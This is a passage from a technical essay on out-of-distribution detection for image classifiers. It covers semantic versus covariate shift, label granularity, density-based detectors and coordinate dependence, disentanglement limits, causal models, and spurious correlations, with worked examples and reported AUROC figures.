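Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, xⱼ is the value of the feature, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. If both terms have the same sign as the weight, every training step moves the weight closer to zero. Once all the weights on the C axes are zero, a shift in C does not change the output.

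This also assumes that the classifier's average predicted probability stays equal across classes throughout training, and that the covariance never has the opposite sign to the weight. Long and colleagues justify the second assumption by saying that a positive weight makes a class's probability rise with the feature. That is not always true, because softmax compares the classes. If "dog" has a weight of 1 on some feature and "cat" a weight of 2, raising the feature makes "dog" less probable. The theorem still holds, because the sum over all classes of covariance times weight is never negative, so the weights on that feature shrink as a group.

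### The theorem in four dimensions

Long and colleagues illustrate the theorem with four training classes in four dimensions, centred at (2, 2, 2, 2), (2, −2, 2, 2), (−2, 2, 2, 2) and (−2, −2, 2, 2). The differences between consecutive centres are (0, 4, 0, 0), (4, −4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0, 0). The last two coordinates of every difference are zero, so S consists of the first two dimensions and C of the last two.

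After training, the weights on the first two features were close to 1.19 or −1.19, and none of the weights on the last two was larger than about 0.003. The researchers then tested whether detectors could distinguish new groups from the class centred on (2, 2, 2, 2). The table gives the AUROC in per cent, so 50 is chance. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw class scores, and a low value suggests novelty.

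| Centre of the new group | Distance moved in S | Distance moved in C | MSP | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 51.5 |
| (2, 2, −2, −2) | 0 | 5.7 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 51.8 |
| (0, 2, 2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 79.3 | 73.4 | 75.3 |
| (0, 2, −2, −2) | 2 | 5.7 | 79.6 | 74.8 | 76.4 |

The group in the top row is identical to the training class, so no detector could do better than chance. Moving the group 5.7 units in C made no real difference, but moving it 2 units in S made it detectable. This is because the classifier's weights give inputs at (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, −2, −2) the same highest class probability, about 0.98. At (0, 2, 2, 2), halfway between two training classes, the highest probability falls to about 0.50.

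A shift in S is necessary for detection but may not be enough. With the same weights, an input at (4, 4, 2, 2) has moved in S, away from all the other classes, and its highest probability rises above 0.999. MSP would rank it as more familiar than the training data. Long and colleagues propose counting a group as "tractable OOD" only if its centre is at least a set distance, measured in S, from every training class. A group of such inputs could meet that requirement, and MSP could still fail to detect it.

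A new label does not guarantee a shift in S either. If a classifier has two classes, cats and dogs, S is the line through their centres. If the foxes' centre has the same position along that line as the dogs', foxes are undetectable by the theorem, even though "fox" is not a training label. If there are many more classes than dimensions, S can fill the whole space, as Long and colleagues note in the revised paper, and there are then no covariates left to ignore.

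### Why the complement needs an inner product

The original definition of C is incomplete because many spaces satisfy X = S ⊕ C. If X is a plane and S is its horizontal axis, C could be any other line through the origin. But moving along a slanted line also changes the horizontal position, which would change the classifier's output and make the theorem false.

Choosing the vertical line requires an inner product, the rule that determines which directions are perpendicular. The original proof uses the ordinary inner product, but the definition doesn't mention it. The revised paper adds it to the definition. This choice is correct because the classes share the identity matrix as their covariance. If they shared some other covariance matrix Σ, the best linear classifier would ignore a direction c when (μᵢ − μⱼ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ c = 0 for every pair of classes. When Σ is the identity matrix, this is the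 ordinary test for perpendicular directions.

The difference matters once features are correlated. Suppose the dog-and-cat classifier uses a shape score, which averages 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a brightness score, which averages 0 for both. Within each class, both scores have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because ears show up more clearly in bright photographs. The best linear classifier then uses shape minus half of brightness, to correct for the effect of light. For a dog with a shape score of 1 and a brightness score of −4, the output is 1 + 2 = 3, compared with 1 for a typical dog. Brightness is perpendicular to S in the ordinary sense, but it still changes the output. Even in this simple setting, the line between semantic and covariate depends on correlations in the training data as well as on the labels.

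### One hundred breeds or one dog

Long and colleagues also tried the idea on a ResNet-18, a standard nonlinear image network, because photographs do not form round clouds of points. They counted 126 dog classes in ImageNet-1K and picked 100 at random. One network learned these breeds as 100 separate classes, while a second learned them all as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. For both networks, the researchers tested whether detectors could distinguish the remaining 26 breeds from the 100 in the training data. They also tested the second network on 20 new non-dog classes.

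| Training labels | Novel images | AUROC, energy score | Range over ten detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate breeds | 26 unseen breeds | 74.9 | 61.0 to 75.4 |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | 26 unseen breeds | 51.5 | 48.4 to 52.3 |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | 20 unseen classes, no dogs | 81.5 | 66.7 to 82.4 |

The network trained on separate breeds could detect photographs of unseen breeds as novel, but the network trained with all breeds labelled "dog" could not. The last row shows that the second network was not bad at detecting novelty in general. As the theory would suggest, detection improved along with classification when the network was trained on separate breeds, but stayed near 50 throughout training when the breeds were merged.

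However, the two versions differed in their share of dog images as well as their labels. The researchers sampled all classes equally often, so every image used to train the first network showed a dog, compared with only one in a hundred for the second. Training on fewer dogs might account for part of the gap.

The revised paper contains a cleaner comparison, in which only the labels differ. DomainNet is a collection of pictures of objects in six styles, including paintings, clip art and quick line drawings. Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 to name 300 kinds of object and another to name five styles, using the same pictures for both. They then tested the networks on 50 new kinds of object in the familiar styles. The energy score had an AUROC of 74.2 with the object labels and 51.7 with the style labels. They also repeated the dog experiment with a ResNet-50, and the energy score's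 three AUROCs were much the same as before, at 76.2, 52.2 and 80.7.

### Which labels?

A defender of the class list can accept all of these results, because if the only label for dogs is "dog", a detector that treats an unseen breed as familiar has made no mistake. But the photographs do not determine whether the list should contain "dog" or a hundred breeds, so what counts as new depends on how specific someone chose to make the labels. In the revised paper, Long and colleagues accept an unseen breed as a fair test of a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, which has many breed classes, but not of one trained on CIFAR-10, which has a single "dog" class.

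Some inputs do not fit well into classes at any level of detail. Ahmed and Courville mention the liger, a cross between a lion and a tiger, and suggest that a classifier trained on lions and tigers should assign it a 50% probability of being a lion and 50% of being a tiger. On a strict reading of the class list, however, a liger is new because its label is missing.

Long and colleagues exclude the unseen breed because the CIFAR-10 classifier has no means of detecting it. That is a good reason not to count the miss against the detector, but it does not make the difference unimportant. Ahmed and Courville want laboratories to detect new strains of pathogens quickly. A classifier trained only to tell bacteria from fungi could not detect a new strain of bacterium, just as the network trained on the label "dog" could not detect unseen breeds. The microbiologist would then have reason to relabel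 the training data, but would have no reason to stop looking for new strains.

### Labels where there are no training data

Choosing a grain still leaves open how the labels apply to inputs unlike any in the training data. The usual definition of covariate shift, which *SmoothOperator* repeats, requires P(y|x) to stay the same, but the training distribution does not determine P(y|x) for inputs that never occur in it. The reason is that the conditional probability is a ratio:

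P(y|x) = P(x, y) / P(x)

If the training distribution gives night photographs a density of zero, the ratio that defines P(y|x) is 0/0 for a night photograph, so any value of P(y|x) is compatible with the training distribution.

For example, one labelling rule might call an animal a dog in any light, while another might call it a dog by day and a "nocturnal animal" after dark. The two rules agree on every photograph in a training set taken by day. A photograph of a dog at night is a covariate shift under the first rule, because the dog keeps its label, and a semantic shift under the second, because it belongs to a new class. The second rule is silly, but nothing in the data excludes it. People reject it because they already know what "dog" means and how to apply the word at night. Calling a change "label-preserving" therefore presupposes a rule for labelling new inputs.

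The same is true of the fox. Yang and colleagues define semantic shift in *ImageNet-OOD* without using P(y|x), but their definition starts from test images that already have labels, so somebody has applied a labelling rule to them.

Trained networks face a similar problem where data are missing. The revised paper has a second theorem, which drops the Gaussian classes and the linear classifier but assumes that the features are independent and that the model's response to a covariate c has a constant slope within the region in question. It limits that slope:

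|∂f/∂c| ≤ 4ε / (pₘ · P · K · (b − a)²)

Here f is the model, ε is an upper limit on its average loss, and a and b are the ends of the region's range of c. P is the probability that an input falls within the region, K is a constant that depends on the loss function, and pₘ is the lowest density of c within the range. As the loss approaches zero, so does the slope, and the model learns to ignore the covariate. But halving pₘ doubles the limit, and if pₘ is zero there is no limit. A network trained on daylight photographs can learn to ignore the difference between bright and dull days and still respond to night in any way. The linear theorem avoids this problem because a linear function that is flat over one interval is flat everywhere.

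The DomainNet results fit this reading. Long and colleagues also tested the networks on familiar objects in a style left out of training, and repeated the experiment with three different styles. The table gives the AUROC of the energy score.

| Style left out | Network trained on objects | Network trained on styles |
|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Infographics | 79.5 | 83.6 |
| Clip art | 56.5 | 85.2 |

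In the middle column, only clip art comes close to 50, although every style should if style were a covariate for a network that had learned objects. Long and colleagues suggest that clip art resembles the paintings and photographs in the training data, whereas the quick drawings are very different from the other styles. The network named the object correctly in 61.7% of the clip art and 14.5% of the quick drawings.

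Long and colleagues infer that the shift to quick drawings lies partly within the network's Semantic Difference Space, their new name for the Semantic Space. This stretches their definition of the space as the differences that determine the correct label, because a quick drawing of a cup has the same label as a photograph of one. If the space also includes whatever the network reacts to, it depends on the network as well as the labels, and nobody can use it to predict which new styles a detector will flag.

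### Labels as a record of a purpose

The best reply to both difficulties is that nobody starts from the data alone. The revised paper notes that in practice the classes are "typically fixed by the primary task". A kennel club that needs to know breeds will label breeds, and a company that makes an automatic dog door will label dogs. Whoever wrote the labels also knew how to apply them to unfamiliar cases. The dog door company means "dog" to include dogs at night, because they also need to get in. The labels then record a decision that somebody had good reason to make, so the engineer who builds the detector does not have to make it again.

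This works well when the same people choose the classes and use the system, but less well when the classes are borrowed. An engineer who builds the dog door from a network trained on ImageNet-1K inherits its many dog breeds as classes, and the detector may keep out a dog because its breed is not among them. Under this reply, the labels also serve as evidence of a purpose, and that evidence can be incomplete. Labels for "dog" and "cat" show that the company wanted to tell the two apart, but not whether it would want a fox to trigger an alarm or to be treated like any other animal that is not a dog.

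### Detectors that bypass the classifier

The Semantic Space theorem applies only to detectors whose information about an input comes entirely from the classifier. In the four-dimensional example, all the training classes have a mean of 2 on the third and fourth features, so the sum of those two features is usually close to 4. For the group centred on (2, 2, −2, −2), it is usually close to −4. A detector that added the two features would have an AUROC above 99.99%, compared with 51.4% for MSP, and would need only the training inputs, without their labels.

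Real networks also retain more information than standard detectors use. In the revised paper, Long and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple additional classifier, to separate known from novel images by their features in an ImageNet network. On the hard part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the probe had an AUROC of 96.8, compared with 77.2 for the best of ten detectors. But the probe learned from examples of the novel images, which a deployed detector would not have.

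Detectors that ignore labels can miss new classes. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proves a result, called label blindness, about systems that learn without labels and keep only the information their training objective requires. If that objective is statistically independent of the labels that define the ID set, such a system is guaranteed to fail at detecting new classes. For instance, a network that had learned only to judge the time of day could discard everything about ears and muzzles, and would then be unable to distinguish a fox at noon from a dog at noon. The detector that adds the third and fourth features would keep that information if the features recorded it, but it would raise the same alarm whether they measured the animal's shape or the light.

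## The view that the data distribution decides

A detector can work without labels if it flags inputs that are improbable under the distribution of the training data. It needs a density, a function p(x) that is high where training inputs are concentrated and low where they are sparse. An engineer usually sets a threshold on p(x) so that, say, 95% of the training distribution lies above it. If the model has learned the density of daylight photographs well, both the daylight fox and the night dog should fall below the threshold.

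### The case for flagging the improbable

This view is attractive mainly because nobody has to decide in advance what matters. Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, point out that a generative model, which learns to describe the training data as a whole, can detect unusual inputs whatever the images are for. They work on imaging equipment, where a change in the noise may mean that a sensor is failing. As in the factory inspector's case, a list of classes would not help detect such a change.

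Labels can also be hard to get. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, give the example of microscope images of tissue, which only experts can label. In one of their tests, healthy tissue is ID and tumours are OOD, so the detector has to find tumours without having seen a labelled one.

The method is also a cautious default, because someone can look at a flagged photograph of a dog at night and dismiss the alarm, whereas a classifier's mistake on an unflagged photograph may go unnoticed.

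Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the view a mathematical justification. Let P_I be the density of ID inputs and P_O the density of OOD inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the best possible ranking orders inputs by the ratio

r(x) = P_O(x) / P_I(x)

Ranking inputs by the ratio P_O(x) / P_I(x), the density of novel inputs over the training density, catches at least as many novel inputs as any other ranking at any given rate of false alarms. If novel inputs are uniformly distributed, P_O is a constant c and the ratio is c / P_I(x), which is highest where the training density is lowest. A detector that ranks inputs by low density then has the highest possible AUROC. Järve and colleagues consider uniformity a possible assumption for someone who has no idea where novel inputs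 will turn up.

### Low and high frequencies

A density covers everything in the input, including features that an engineer may want to ignore. Viviers and colleagues propose a way to separate semantic from covariate shift using the images alone. The low frequencies of an image are its gradual changes, such as broad areas of light and dark, and the high frequencies are its fine details, such as texture and noise. The researchers blur an image x with a filter l, which gives the low-frequency part x_L = l(x), and subtract the result from the original to get the high-frequency part x_H = x − l(x). They then define the two shifts as follows:

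| Shift | P(x_L) | P(x_H given x_L) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Changes | Stays about the same |
| Covariate | Stays about the same | Changes |

A noisy sensor fits the second row because it changes an image's fine detail but not its broad shapes. CovariateFlow is a detector trained to model the fine detail that normally accompanies a given blurred image. Its average AUROC was 74.9% on corrupted copies of CIFAR-10 and 72.3% on corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes.

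To reach these figures, Viviers and colleagues had to give up the rule that low density means novelty. With density alone, the same model scored 58.3% and 25.5%. The second figure is far below chance, so the model usually assigned a higher density to the corrupted images than to the clean ones. The better-performing novelty score adds two distances from the training average, one for the logarithm of the density and one for the size of its gradient, so unusually high values also count as evidence of novelty.

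The definition works only if fine texture never defines a class and broad changes are never nuisances. But a pathologist may recognise a tumour by its texture. Nightfall darkens the whole photograph, which is a change at the lowest frequency, so the night dog would be a semantic shift. Viviers and colleagues themselves count different lighting as covariate shift, include changes of contrast in their tests, and want a detector that reacts to covariate shift "affecting all frequency bands". Their definition does not allow for covariate shift of that kind. The night fox changes both parts of the image and so fits neither row of the table.

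Frequency also depends on the distance between the camera and the animal. The researchers' filter blurs over about one pixel, so it would put most of the contrast of spots two pixels wide into the high-frequency part. If the photographer stepped closer and the same spots became twenty pixels wide, nearly all of their contrast would stay in the low-frequency part, and the animal's coat would count as semantic content instead of a covariate. The researchers chose this blur width because it gave the best results on corrupted images, so examples of the shifts they wanted to detect helped set the boundary between the two.

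### Independence from the relevant features

Particle physicists have a statistical definition of irrelevance. In *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features*, Freytsis, Perelstein and San (2023) searched simulated collisions for signs of a new particle. Such a particle can decay into two jets (narrow sprays of other particles), whose combined mass tends to be close to the original particle's mass. They therefore looked for anomalies among collisions with a combined jet mass of 3.3 to 3.7 TeV, and used other measurements to distinguish them from ordinary background collisions.

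For methods that estimate densities, Freytsis and colleagues call a measurement y irrelevant if

p(m, x₁, …, x_K, y) = p(m, x₁, …, x_K) · p(y)

Here m is the combined mass and x₁ to x_K are the relevant measurements. The equation means that y is statistically independent of all of them, so knowing y does not help predict them. It must hold for both the background and the anomalies, with the same p(y) in both. If a detector then compares the density of all events with the density of the background by taking their ratio, p(y) cancels.

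This definition is useful because irrelevant measurements can make a density estimator perform much worse. The researchers added up to 16 columns of random numbers to the data. With all 16, an estimator built from a neural network did no better than guessing, while one built from decision trees performed almost as well as before. A decision tree splits the data on one column at a time, so it can ignore a useless column.

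However, the definition assumes much of what a novelty detector is supposed to find out. Somebody has to supply the mass and the relevant measurements before anyone can test whether y is independent of them. The measurements must also come in separate columns, but a photograph has no column for "brightness of the scene" or "shape of the ears". Finally, the condition has to hold for the anomalies, which the training data may not contain. Suppose lighting is independent of species in a collection of dog and cat photographs. If foxes come out mostly at night, lighting helps to detect them and is therefore relevant, but no study of the dogs and cats could have revealed this. Freytsis and colleagues could be sure that their random columns were irrelevant because they had generated them that way.

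### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise a more basic objection, which applies even if the engineer knows the true density exactly. A density measures probability per unit of length, area or volume, so it changes when someone stretches or compresses the scale. For one variable x and a new scale t = f(x), the rule is

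p_T(t) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|

Suppose x is a brightness reading between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so bright readings are more common than dark ones. Recording t = x² instead divides the density by the derivative, 2x, which gives 2x / 2x = 1, a uniform density. If someone records x⁴, the derivative is 4x³ and the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is highest for dark readings.

| Recorded quantity | Density | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.9 | Flagged first |
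|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2x | 0.2 | 1.8 | The dark reading |
| x² | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| x⁴ | 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.62 | The bright reading |

All three rows describe the same photographs, and anyone can recover x from x² or x⁴. Cameras often apply similar curves before storing an image. Le Lan and Dinh argue that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself, not on how someone recorded it. They propose the principle that, with unlimited data, a detector's verdicts should stay the same under every continuous and invertible change of representation. Density-based detectors violate this principle.

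Le Lan and Dinh also prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make the density at every point equal any chosen score s. The proof assumes that the original density p is positive everywhere on a convex region, and that s is continuous and never drops below some positive number. Stretching one coordinate by the factor p/s is enough, because dividing p by p/s gives s. An engineer could therefore rank the inputs by any such score and find coordinates in which the true density gives the same ranking.

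Le Lan and Dinh show that requiring the features to follow a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, does not help in two or more dimensions. For any two points, some invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map converts to coordinates in which the data are uniform, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and then converts back. The distribution stays the same because rotating a uniform region does not alter its density.

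Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested how changing coordinates affects trained detectors. They drew background data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies from one with mean 1. An autoencoder and a normalizing flow, both trained only on the background, did reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed after a change of coordinates that made the background uniform. After another change, which compressed the scale where the anomalies lay, they tended to keep background events and discard the anomalies. Changes that only shift and rescale the data are harmless, because they multiply every density by the same number.

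A third detector performed equally well in every version. It had learned to distinguish pure background from a mixture with 10% anomalies, which amounts to estimating a ratio of two densities. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

This also clarifies the result of Järve and colleagues. If novel readings are uniform in x, the ratio r(x) is 1/(2x). In terms of t = x², the training density is 1 and the density of novel readings is 1/(2x), so the ratio is the same. The best ranking does not depend on the coordinates, but novel readings that are uniform in x are not uniform in x². Assuming uniformity is therefore a claim about where novel inputs will turn up, and it is misleading to call it neutral. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that detection by density is "inherently space-dependent". They suspect that there is always some space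 in which novel inputs are uniform, but an engineer would need to know how novel inputs are distributed to find it.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Unlike densities, the probabilities of whole groups of inputs do not depend on coordinates. If 1% of the training photographs show snow, the figure is still 1% after any invertible transformation. But someone must first choose to group photographs by snow rather than by one of countless other criteria. Satosi Watanabe showed in 1969 that if all possible groups are treated alike, there is no basis for calling some things more similar than others. His result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

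If every possible collection of n different objects counts as a class, there are 2ⁿ classes, because each object can be either in or out. Any two of the objects share 2ⁿ⁻² classes, because each of the other n − 2 objects can still be in or out. So if similarity means the number of shared classes, all pairs are equally similar.

Three photographs (a dog in daylight, a dog at night and a fox in daylight) can form eight different classes, including the empty one, and each pair of photographs appears together in two of them.

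| Pair | Classes that contain both |
|---|---|
| Daylight dog and night dog | Dogs; all three |
| Daylight dog and daylight fox | Daylight animals; all three |
| Night dog and daylight fox | Things that are a night dog or a daylight fox; all three |

The proof applies to the class in the last row as it does to the others, although that class looks contrived and English has no word for it. Excluding it would require a reason to prefer some classes over others.

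We can avoid this by giving the classes different weights. If "dogs" counts three times as much as any other class, the daylight dog's similarity score is 3 + 1 = 4 with the night dog and 1 + 1 = 2 with the fox. If "daylight animals" gets the triple weight instead, the two scores swap. Leaving out the contrived class is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

Training frequencies alone can't supply the weights a novelty detector needs. Suppose each class gets a weight that depends only on how often its members occur in training, and all the training photographs show daylight dogs. Night dogs and foxes then have a frequency of zero, so every class that contains the daylight dog has a frequency of 100% and the same weight. The night dog and the fox each share two such classes with the daylight dog, so they still come out equally similar to it. Frequencies can distinguish among things that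 occurred in training, but not among the unseen things a novelty detector has to judge.

### Rotating the factors

Researchers call a representation of images disentangled if a change in one underlying factor, such as species, pose or lighting, changes only one part of it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no algorithm can guarantee such a representation from unlabelled data alone. An engineer with only unlabelled images therefore cannot rely on an algorithm to find the separate factors to choose among.

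Suppose two independent factors produce each photograph, the animal's shape a and the brightness b, and that both follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(a, b) = (1/2π) · exp(−(a² + b²)/2)

The joint density of a and b depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the centre, so the cloud of points is round. If we define two new factors, u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, then u² + v² = a² + b², so their joint density has the same formula and they are also independent Gaussians. Somebody who sees only the photographs cannot tell whether a and b produced them or u and v did, because the probability of any given photograph is the same under both accounts.

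| Photograph | a (shape) | b (brightness) | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| The same dog at night | 1 | −4 | −2.12 | 3.54 |
| A strangely shaped animal in bright light | −3 | 4 | 0.71 | −4.95 |

A detector that keeps a and ignores b gives the dog the same score by day and by night, and flags the strange animal as unusual. A detector that keeps u and ignores v flags the night photograph as unusual but cannot distinguish the strange animal from the dog. On the training data, the two detectors raise false alarms equally often. An independence test doesn't help to choose between them either, because b is independent of a and v is independent of u.

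The theorem holds for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, not only Gaussian ones. Locatello and colleagues convert each factor into a Gaussian, rotate the result and convert it back. The new factors have the same distribution as the old ones, but each depends on all the old ones.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Settings and random starting values mattered more, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels. Reusing settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time.

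### What real data can add

All three arguments allow possibilities that may never occur in practice. A camera is unlikely to apply a transformation designed to mislead a detector, and Le Lan and Dinh know of few cases of anyone tampering with inputs this way. When Kasieczka and colleagues moved from Gaussians to realistic measurements of simulated collisions, the choice of coordinates still affected the results, but less. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not account for the structure of real data. An inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others, may be enough to make a model learn shape and brightness rather than mixtures of the two.

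A modest bias is sometimes enough to recover the factors without labels. Suppose shape and brightness are uniformly distributed instead of Gaussian, so that the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent, because an extreme value of one forces the other towards the middle. If the engineer assumes that the images mix the factors only by adding multiples of them, she can therefore recover the original axes. Statisticians have long used this result for independent factors that are not Gaussian. The theorem still holds, but its alternative factors now need a nonlinear transformation, which the assumption rules out. The causal view relies on data from several environments, such as different cameras or hospitals, which can narrow the possibilities further.

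The best evidence that biases can work comes from Ding and colleagues. Density models trained on pixels have performed poorly, and one that the team trained on CIFAR-10 assigned a higher probability to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The team therefore estimated the density of features from networks that others had already trained without labels. The ID set was ImageNet-1K. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for one OOD set, the nature photographs of iNaturalist, and the average over four OOD sets.

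| Source of the features | iNaturalist | Average of four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 41.4 | 63.8 |
| DINO | 86.7 | 87.2 |
| DINOv2 | 99.3 | 93.2 |

So a detector can do very well without labels. But every row used the same density method, with only the features changed. KNN, the nearest-neighbour detector, had almost the same averages as the density method (66.6, 87.3 and 93.1). Most of the success therefore seems to come from the representation.

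The networks differ in several ways, including the amount of data they were trained on, so the table cannot show which bias helped. The training task is one candidate. MAE learns to fill in hidden parts of an image, whereas DINO learns to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image. The people who chose those alterations decided that framing and colour matter less than content. Their choice gives the network much less guidance than a list of classes would, but it still teaches the network what to ignore.

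A defender of the view could restrict the claim to inputs that the training source would never produce. If it never produces night photographs, their density is zero and stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images gives every possible image a positive density. In practice, a finite training set also does not show which images the source could produce. Nearly every new photograph differs from all the earlier ones in some pixel, so the engineer again needs a way to measure distance to decide whether it is far enough from them to count as impossible.

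The distribution is thus informative once somebody has chosen a representation and guessed what novel inputs are like. With good features, flagging improbable inputs is a sensible default, particularly where labels are scarce. But the data cannot determine which factors to ignore and which to react to. Suppose a network had separated shape from brightness perfectly, using whatever biases it needed. Both would be independent factors that vary from photograph to photograph, and their distribution would not identify brightness as the nuisance.

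## The view that causal structure decides

On the causal view, light is a nuisance variable because changing it does not change the correct label. A dog in front of a camera is still a dog after someone turns off the lights, but if someone replaces it with a fox, "dog" is no longer the correct label. This difference between the two changes is not represented in any density.

### Content, circumstance and label

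Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, express this idea as a model with two hidden factors. The content s includes such things as an object's shape, and the circumstance c includes its background and lighting. Both factors produce the image x, but the label y depends only on the content:

x ~ p(x | s, c)

y ~ p(y | s)

A nuisance variable is then any part of c, even if it predicts the label well in the training data.

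Liu and colleagues decide which factor causes what by asking what would happen if somebody intervened. They imagine a photographer who takes a picture and labels it. Changing the object's shape would change both the picture and the label, whereas changing the background would change only the picture. Breaking the camera's sensor would not change the label, and scribbling on the label would not change the picture, so neither the picture nor the label causes the other. Moreno-Torres and colleagues had sorted problems by whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs, but in Liu and colleagues' model the content, such as the object's shape, causes both the inputs and the label.

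Content and circumstance can still be correlated. Desks usually stand in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but a desk in a bedroom is still a desk. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) attributes such correlations to a hidden common cause. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) also allows content to influence circumstance, but not the reverse. For example, a duck's species affects where photographers find it, but moving the duck to a car park does not change its species.

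Liu and colleagues assume that the two formulas above hold everywhere, and that only p(s, c), the mixture of contents and circumstances, changes from one setting to another. This helps with the night dog. Training on daylight photographs leaves P(y|x) undefined for a photograph taken at night, but p(y|s) is defined because the dog's shape occurred in training. However, this result relies on the assumption that the label depends on s alone, which somebody who calls dogs "nocturnal animals" after dark would reject.

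### Why prediction is not enough

The causal view explains why a detector should ignore the background however well it predicts the class. ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits, is an extreme case. *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which digits are labelled by whether they are below 5, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Colour agrees with the label in about 90% of one training set and 80% of another, so it predicts the label better than the digit does. In a third set, the relation between colour and label is reversed. A classifier with ordinary training was right only 10.2% of the time on that set, where guessing would have been right about half the time, evidently because it had learned the colour. Changing a digit's colour doesn't change which digit it is, so the causal view counts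 colour as a nuisance even where it is the better predictor.

Researchers can also check the claim by varying the setting. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes a method that cuts out the object in each training image and uses an image generator to place it in four new backgrounds. If people would give the object the same label in all four, the background does not cause the label.

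### A bird classifier that learned the background

A spurious correlation links the label to something that does not cause it. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) studied how such correlations harm novelty detection. Its main test used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or land. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can label most images correctly from the background alone.

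A small version of their mathematical model shows how this causes trouble. Suppose a shape score averages 1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a background score does the same because of the correlation. Both scores have a variance of 1 and are independent within each class, and the two classes are equally common. The best classifier on the training data then computes

log-odds of "waterbird" = 2 × shape + 2 × background

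and the logistic function converts the log-odds into a probability. A boat has no bird shape at all, so its shape score is 0.

| Image | Shape | Background | MSP, both scores | MSP, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Waterbird on land | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Boat on water | 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Boat on the open sea | 0 | 3 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

With both scores, the detector ranks the boat on the open sea as the most familiar of the four images and the waterbird on land as the most novel. It therefore misses a new object in a familiar setting and wrongly flags a familiar bird in an unusual one. A classifier that used shape alone would rank both birds as more familiar than both boats.

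Ming and colleagues prove that, for any confidence below 100%, a strong enough background can produce that confidence in an image with no bird. In this example, a background score of 2.3 gives a confidence of 99%. The shape-only classifier succeeds only under the further assumption that new objects have a shape score near 0. A new animal with a shape score of 3 would get a confidence of 99.8% from shape alone.

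Ming and colleagues varied the share of birds that appeared on their usual background. They tested a detector based on the energy score on pictures of water and land without birds, and on three unrelated image sets, including SVHN's house numbers. The table gives the FPR95, the percentage of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better.

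| Birds on their usual background | Scenes without birds | Average of unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9 | 19.2 |
| 70% | 74.2 | 37.4 |
| 90% | 74.4 | 51.3 |

Detection became worse as the correlation grew stronger, and the classifier's mistakes fit the explanation. It called 93.9% of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes landbirds. But the scores for scenes without birds varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the rise from 59.9 to 74.4 is only moderate evidence. The correlation also cannot account for the whole problem, because the detector still passed most of the empty scenes in the first row, at 50%, where the background carries no information about the class.

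Using the classifier's internal features helped much more with the unrelated images than with the scenes. At 70%, the feature-based detector MDS had an FPR95 of 0.8 on the unrelated sets and 69.4 on the scenes, compared with 47.5 and 74.7 for MSP. The features evidently contained enough information to reject an image of a house number, but they were still similar for lakes with and without a duck.

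### Training a classifier to ignore the background

Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term shared-nuisance OOD for such inputs, which have new content but appear in circumstances that occurred in training. They consider these inputs common in practice because familiar and novel things usually appear in the same places. A defective product, for instance, appears on the same factory floor as the working ones.

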